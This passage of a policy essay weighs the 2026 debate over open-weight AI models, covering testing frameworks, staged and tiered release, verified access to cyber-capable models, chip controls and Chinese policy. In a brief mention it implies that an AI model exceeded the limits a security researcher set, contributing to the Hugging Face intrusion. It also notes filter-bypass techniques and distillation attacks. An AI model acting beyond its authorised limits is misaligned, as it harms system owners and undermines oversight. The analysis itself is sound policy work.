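His main worry, authoritarian states with stronger models than the United States has, does not depend on openness, since China might give its most dangerous model only to its army and its security ministry. His second worry is about cyberattacks, biological attacks and misaligned models, and here he does think that open weights may add to the danger. He proposed three measures:

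1. The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop the smuggling of chips.
2. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on huge numbers of answers from a competitor's.
3. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass through safety tests before release.

The first two measures are mainly about the balance of power between states, although Amodei also expects chip controls to reduce misuse a little by slowing developers who are not subject to American law. The third is about what models can do. He wants open models to be tested for danger rather than judged in advance, and he accepts that testing would have to include China to work.

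The government has gone furthest in restricting Chinese companies' access to computing power. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, since 19 November it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres outside China.

Both sides oppose a ban and accept that companies may act against unlawful copying of closed models, though the letter's signatories insist that distillation is also a normal technique and want narrow rules. The two sides disagree about whether broad access favours defenders. The tests of GLM-5.3 and the trials in biology, described above, do not clearly support either side across both fields.

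On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a third statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the automation of AI research, if that proved necessary. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI had signed the first letter days earlier, so the two campaigns split the industry differently. Wanting governments to leave current open models alone is compatible with wanting them to be able to slow future research.

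### David Sacks and the "DMV for AI"

David Sacks, an investor who had led Trump's AI policy, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means using fear of AI to obtain rules that only a company like Anthropic could easily meet. In August he called Amodei's idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval and an advantage for China, which he did not expect to adopt the same limits.

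Sacks summed up the disagreement by saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while he and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". Sacks therefore accepts that capability matters, but unlike Amodei, he fears the people who would control frontier AI more than the people who would download it.

Amodei answered that Anthropic usually supports exemptions for smaller companies and less capable models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but thought open models only partly solved this, because running them also takes a lot of computing power. Kahn agreed with him on regulation, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

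The comparison with restaurants doesn't address the worry about delay, because restaurants aren't racing competitors in China. If tests took 30 days and only American companies had to wait, they would lose between a seventh and a quarter of the four-to-seven-month lead that AISI measured in hacking. That is a significant loss, but far too small to put China ahead.

### What each side stands to gain

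Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models, so it profits no matter who trained them. Microsoft rents out computing power, Hugging Face hosts open models, and Meta, Mistral and Reflection publish them. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that would rather not pay frontier prices for every task, and the letter promises them this saving.

Google and OpenAI signed a letter that asks the government not to restrict open weights but does not commit any signatory to publishing its own best model. Axios remarked that the two companies' signatures left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three depend on.

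Anthropic has the most to lose from cheap competition. Kahn cites a report that its annualized revenue was about $65 billion in August, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei opposes a ban on Chinese models, though he admits that one would have protected the company. But his proposals would help Anthropic too. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow the Chinese companies that undercut its prices, and a large company can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small one that narrowly misses an exemption.

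Some critics also think Anthropic is poorly placed to object to copying, since it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Neither that complaint nor Nvidia's interest in selling chips shows whether distillation is harmful or open models are dangerous. Almost everyone in this dispute has recommended a policy that would make their own company richer, so the recommendation alone is little evidence either way.

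Anthropic has acted against distillation without waiting for the government. In October it stopped users from editing the record of a conversation in ways that helped them extract the model's reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

### Washington since the letters

The administration sided with the letter on the main point. On 4 August officials showed companies the testing framework that Trump's June order had called for. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models, which the government would review for 30 days before release, and does not restrict open models once they are out. The week before, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and two members of his cabinet.

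For safety, this is backwards, because nobody can recall an open model if a test misses something. The administration's reasons were partly practical, since Moonshot was never going to submit Kimi K3 to a voluntary American test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought officials also feared a closed "oligopoly" more than Chinese competition.

Officials told companies at the same meeting that they might later extend the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described reports that the White House was preparing to do so. The government has kept the framework secret, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September, so outsiders cannot easily check what it now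 covers.

Some senators want stronger federal powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. It would legally require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block an unsafe release, and the company could challenge the decision in court. In exchange, the draft would override state laws, possibly including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models. If the final bill covered only the very best models, it might not apply to an open model a few months behind them.

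Other members of Congress would rather compete with Chinese open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Energy Department already supports open models through its Genesis Open Models Initiative. Hedlin wants the government to go much further and promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety.

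The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made the strongest official case against Chinese models on 20 November, in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It had examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor use these models. The two committees' chairmen compare the models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later spent $5 billion to replace it. The chairmen add that a company can rename a downloaded model and build it into other products, so that nobody knows where it came from.

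*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the 12 recommendations, which include that the government support an American alternative, make companies keep a record of the AI components in their products, and bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive jobs in critical infrastructure. These measures address dependence and hidden flaws, but they would do little about misuse, for the reason Amodei gave in July.

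A rule about what Airbnb may install would not have prevented the attack that the committee itself uses as an example. In late September and early October, somebody broke into several large South Korean banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the reports are right, this attack with an open model was more serious than the earlier cases of WormGPT and LameHug.

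Putting a company on the Entity List also has limits. Z.ai, which the committee calls by its older name, Zhipu, was already on the list when it released the weights of GLM-5.3. The listing makes it harder for Americans to sell to Z.ai, but it did not prevent the release. According to Zhou, the government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation by mid-October.

### What China wants

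In his speech to the World AI Conference on 17 July, Xi Jinping offered four views on AI. The first called for openness and shared benefit, and the second for awareness of risk and for AI that is secure and controllable. He closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. Many people outside China took the speech as a promise of open weights, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks they overlooked what Xi said about risk and control.

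The phrase "open source and openness" had also appeared earlier, in China's 2017 national AI plan. Today's language models did not yet exist, and the phrase meant sharing technology in general. Chinese leaders have long said that development and security depend on each other. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two for open models.

China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues note that these rules deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with dangerous capabilities. But the government does not need a new law to act. Webster has no doubt that it could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so officials must have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

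Open release puts Chinese technology into products around the world and may win customers for Chinese cloud services. It brings Chinese start-ups attention, investors and staff, and it suits companies that lack the chips to serve every customer themselves. It also puts competitive pressure on American companies that charge high prices.

The House Homeland Security Committee describes the same policy as a plan to make other countries dependent. It cites an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who wrote of combining cheap exports with ties that are hard to break. Meanwhile, state funds help developers bear heavy losses. The committee is making a case against China, but its evidence is compatible with Webster's, because a government can enjoy the good will that free models bring while hoping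 that customers will find it hard to leave.

If the Communist Party restricts open models, Webster thinks the reason is more likely to be cyberattacks on Chinese interests than use by dissidents, which is the reason people often predict. He doubts that explanation because the authorities already check the identity of people who go online, and the best models need hardware worth millions of dollars. He wrote in August, when Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models in hacking ability. Moonshot has since published the much stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, so any limit Chinese officials have must be higher than it appeared from the models available in July.

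Governments and companies may also restrict access for reasons unrelated to safety. The committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreigners' access to its most advanced models. Such a limit would keep later models from both foreign attackers and foreign hospitals, but they could keep using the versions they had already downloaded.

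China might accept common limits on open models if the United States had leading open models of its own, because the limits would then restrict both countries equally. Hedlin argues that while the United States has none, an American proposal for such limits would look like a way to cripple China's industry. Amodei also thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible, since a pandemic would threaten China too.

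## Which release policies fit both positions?

People who disagree about what causes misuse can still support the same policy. For example, both someone who wants to stop misuse at the point where people act and someone who thinks capable models are themselves a danger might want a developer to warn software makers before it publishes a model that is good at hacking. Other policies appeal to only one of them, and at least one should appeal to neither.

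### Publishing everything, or banning foreign models

Under unrestricted release, a developer publishes a model's weights as soon as it is finished and leaves misuse to the police, banks and DNA suppliers. This suits people who would rather police users than models, and honest users get the model without delay. It is also reasonable for a model that adds little to what anyone can already download. But if a model can guide amateurs through making a virus, nobody will find out until it is too late to correct the mistake by withholding it. Few people defend unrestricted release for every future model, and even the companies behind Nvidia's July letter accept protections against demonstrated harms.

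A government could instead forbid its own companies to use foreign open models, as some US officials reportedly considered doing with Chinese ones. That would keep any hidden flaws in those models out of the companies' products. It would do almost nothing about misuse, because criminals would ignore the ban and the models would remain just as capable. It would also hamper AI research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, says in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Such a ban would also have forbidden Hugging Face to use a Chinese model to investigate the July intrusion into its systems, as it did.

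### Testing models above a threshold

Mandatory testing requires a developer to check a model for dangerous abilities before release, and lets a regulator act on the results. People who worry about capability can support it for that reason. People who would rather defend the targets of attacks can use the results too, since Narayanan and Kapoor want tests to warn defenders of what attackers will soon be able to do. The two groups would still disagree about whether the regulator should be able to block a release.

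The law also has to specify which models need testing. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Governments could block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe and fine companies in proportion to their global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

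These limits exempt universities and start-ups, but like the thresholds in existing laws, they would also have exempted DeepSeek-V3, and possibly GLM-5.3, depending on how much Z.ai spends on research. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may make more sense if dangerous models become cheaper to train. But a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether it exceeds such a threshold. One solution could be to give every large model a short screening test, then fully test those that score well.

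An open model also needs a test of what attackers could turn it into, like the one OpenAI gave gpt-oss. Before Thinking Machines Lab published its Inkling models, it trained variants that complied with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with weapons or hacking than open models people could already download. Four outside organisations also tested the models.

Such work is expensive for a small developer. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), supports exempting smaller developers but thinks AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone.

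### Deciding which attacker to test for

A test can also give a falsely reassuring result if the testers imagine the wrong attacker. Zhang therefore wants them to describe the attacker before they start, using six attributes with four or five levels each.

| Attribute | Radicalised biology researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Level 2 of 5 | Level 3 of 5 |
| Knowledge of the field | Level 3 of 5 | Level 2 of 5 |
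| Organisation | One person | Five people with an informal leader |
| Equipment | A shared university laboratory | Rented computers and bought hacking tools |
| Money | Less than $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | One day to one week |

The researcher and the criminals need different tests, even though a vague description might call both moderately capable. The researcher already knows the science, so Zhang would have trained biologists use the model to plan a long project. The criminals know little about their targets, so he would test whether the model speeds up their research over several sessions.

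Planning time matters too. Half of the American terrorist plots in the data Zhang uses took more than about three months to prepare, whereas Reflection AI gave participants in its biology trial five hours.

Zhang wants developers to publish these profiles in their safety policies and to explain in each model's documentation how the tests matched them. Outside auditors would check this. He does not say how much risk should stop a release, so profiling would improve a testing rule but not replace it.

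Six attributes with these levels allow 12,500 profiles, and a developer eager to publish could choose the attackers its model helps least. Grading attackers is also difficult. Zhang puts the biology researcher at level 2 for technical skill, which he defines as running and controlling one's own copy of a model, but he describes this researcher as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots. Publishing a model also makes it available to every kind of attacker at once, which is why Tse and colleagues conclude that open models may need lower capability thresholds than closed ones.

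### Releasing a model in stages

A staged release gives some people access before others. Z.ai used one for GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, it let selected security partners use it in controlled settings and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

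Z.ai's delay fits both positions, since it gave some defenders a head start and kept honest users waiting only a fortnight. But a fortnight is very short compared with the 90 days that security researchers commonly give a software maker to fix a flaw before they publish the details. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

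Thinking Machines Lab describes a longer release sequence. Trusted defenders first use the model through the developer's service to find and fix flaws. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune it on the developer's machines, for example to build filters that detect attacks, and vetted researchers can study its internals. The public gets monitored access before anyone can download the weights. The plan suits the company's business, since it sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker.

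One purpose of the monitored stage is to reveal how people misuse the model. Finding little misuse would be weak evidence of safety, because a criminal who expects the weights to be released next month has good reason to wait. OpenAI nevertheless relied on such evidence when it published the full GPT-2 in 2019. Thinking Machines Lab says its stages need not end in publication, but it has not yet decided what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next.

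### Running a model through a tiered scheme

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered scheme that would let developers publish most models openly. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as approved scientists get medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without downloading its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements. Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds, so that companies did not simply judge their own products by their own rules.

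The verified downloads are the main weakness because the weights can leak, as those of Meta's first Llama model did. A sandbox is safer, but it is effectively a closed service and would do little for researchers who need the weights themselves.

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 has three zones. A developer can publish a green model in full. A yellow one needs extra protection, such as a staged release or access only for approved users. A red one stays unpublished while the developer reassesses it. To choose a zone, the developer considers what the model could do after modification, who could use it and where they might run it, then compares the danger with society's ability to prevent the harm or recover from it. The same model could therefore be too dangerous in March and acceptable in September, if software makers had fixed enough flaws by then. This partly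 satisfies both positions, because the decision depends on both the model's abilities and the defences around it.

Suppose a developer has built a model called Heron, which is good at hacking and knows a lot of virology. The results in this table are invented.

| Step | What the developer finds | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Tests Heron as built | It completes a simulated network attack in three of ten runs; the best open model manages one | Yellow for hacking |
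| Removes its refusals and trains it further | It completes six of ten runs, and it helps biology graduates do laboratory work they could not do before | Yellow for hacking, red for biology |
| Gives defenders hosted access for three months | They find 900 serious flaws, and most users install fixes for 700 | Still yellow for hacking |
| Retrains it without virology texts and repeats the tests | Biology graduates do no better than with existing open models | Green for biology |
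| Waits three more months | Most users have installed the remaining fixes | Green for both |

The developer can then publish the retrained version. It could not have published Heron just to share its hacking skills while the biology result was red, because anyone who downloads a model gets all its abilities. Retraining might cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers have a reason to filter their data before training.

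The example also assumes that nobody else publishes a similar model during those six months. If a rival did so in the second month, much of the benefit of waiting would disappear. Heron would then add little to the risk from models people could already download, and the developer could argue for a green rating before anyone had fixed any flaws.

Tse and colleagues ask for a "holistic judgment" instead of giving a formula, so two honest developers could put Heron in different zones. They also leave out loss of control, saying there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.AI, and the framework presents the release of GLM-5.3 as a practical example of choosing a suitable release channel.

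### Verified access for defenders

A developer could also keep the weights private and give access to the model's strongest hacking abilities only to people who can show that they defend computer systems. An identity check supplies some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say a model lacks.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how such a system responds to the same kind of request from different customers. When an ordinary user asks for code that exploits a published flaw, GPT-5.5 refuses or offers something safer, such as a program that checks for affected software. A verified defender gets a working exploit to try on a practice system. Only the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber will prepare an attack on a live target, which a company may need when it hires people to test its security. OpenAI still blocks verified defenders' requests for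 help stealing passwords or deploying malware. People who use its most permissive models must also protect their accounts against phishing, since anyone who took over an account would get the same abilities.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted access to their cyber tools, but to different degrees. In April, only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was trying to reach many more defenders by verifying their identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic has since widened access. In October, its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access for security professionals, and on 30 November the company offered Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector.

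OpenAI became more cautious as its models improved. On 5 November, it released GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of concern about misuse (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026). The model wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical*, 2026). OpenAI raised its danger rating from "High" to "Critical". It also trained the model to stay within the limits that a security researcher sets, which addresses the sort of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

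Verified access makes misuse of closed models harder, but companies decide who counts as a defender. Small organisations and foreign ones may wait a long time for approval. They also depend on a service that can suddenly become unavailable, as Mythos 5 did in June. Anthropic first restored it only for selected organisations, after the US government gave permission (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). Mishcon de Reya supports tiered access but wants "real accountability attached".

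Hosting a model does let its developer repair the safeguards. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned with a new filter, which blocked the technique that prompted the government's order in more than 99% of cases. But even a perfect filter would protect people only until an open model could do the same work, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has already matched Mythos 5 in some of AISI's tests. Defenders therefore need continuing access to newer models, and have only a few months to benefit from each.

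### Limits on chips and copying

Governments can also try to slow the development of powerful models in other countries. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are a promising one because they are scarce and traceable, whereas anyone can copy software almost for free.

Chip controls appeal mainly to people who worry about capability. With fewer chips, a rival country trains models more slowly, and its companies can run fewer copies of them. But a terrorist needs only a few rented chips to run a published model, and chip controls do nothing about models that have already been released.

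Chip controls could encourage open release, because a Chinese company without enough chips to serve its customers has more reason to publish its weights and let other companies run the model. If so, the controls would make Chinese models weaker, but more of them would be open. That might be a good trade for someone who fears the Chinese army, but less so for someone who fears criminals.

Developers can also try to stop rivals from distilling their models by watching for suspicious patterns of requests, closing accounts and suing. Anthropic told the US Senate in June that Alibaba had carried out the "largest known distillation attack" against it, according to Quartz (2026). If copying helps to explain why open models are catching up, stopping it would give defenders a longer head start. Lawsuits may not work, though. Mishcon de Reya thinks breach of contract is usually the strongest legal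 claim, but a contract does not bind people who never agreed to it. A strict ban on distillation could also stop small developers from using a normal training method.

### Resilience or non-proliferation?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use "non-proliferation" for policies that limit who can get powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open weights. They think such limits would need unprecedented international cooperation, because the knowledge to build capable models is already widespread. Limits would also concentrate AI in a few companies, and a failure at one of them could then affect everybody. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to prevent attacks and recover from them.

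Mishcon de Reya makes a similar argument from cryptography. Engineers who design a code assume that attackers know exactly how it works, and the firm thinks they should also assume that attackers have powerful AI. The comparison suits software but is less helpful for biology, because a secret key can still protect a code that attackers understand, while people have no equivalent protection against a new virus.

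Dario Amodei replies in Anthropic's July statement that defences against engineered viruses take years. Some other defences are much quicker. An email provider can block a new scam within hours, and a browser maker can send out a fix within days, although a hospital may need years to replace old equipment.

Resilience is therefore a convincing answer to phishing but only a partial answer to pandemics. Yet Amodei's point also counts against relying on restrictions. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in biology, as they do in hacking, withholding a model would not provide enough time to build a defence that takes years. Governments would have to start building it before anyone had trained the dangerous model.

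Some biological defences could be ready sooner. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, recommends stricter screening of DNA orders and better protection for power grids and nuclear plants. A government can require its own DNA suppliers to screen orders without waiting for a vaccine or an agreement with China. People who hold either position have reason to support screening, and it would help even if AI added less to the danger than Amodei fears. The main difficulty is that suppliers, hospitals and taxpayers would bear most of the cost, while developers and their customers would get most of the benefit of the release.

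### When a rule stops at the border

A national testing law binds developers that operate in the country, but it cannot make a foreign company test a model before publishing it elsewhere. One company's precautions do not bind other companies either. After OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for safety tests, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, and Özcan and colleagues say neither company presented comparable evaluations.

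An agreement that covers most developers may still fail to prevent the publication of a dangerous model. Suppose ten companies can build the same dangerous model, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping a promise not to publish it. The chance that all ten keep it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If one breaks the promise, attackers everywhere can get the model. The agreement might still be worthwhile if it delays publication until defenders are ready, which is why Amodei wants testing to include China.

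Governments have more power over businesses inside their borders, including those that host models and rent out chips. Tse and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms could check who their customers are and watch for misuse. But people who upload modified versions often don't keep the original's restrictions, and anyone who already has a copy can run it elsewhere.

Tse and colleagues say that if a model turns out to be dangerous after publication, the response has to shift to everyone else who can reduce the harm. Government testers in Britain and the United States already examine Chinese models after release. They cannot withdraw the weights, but they can tell software makers and hospitals which attacks to prepare for.
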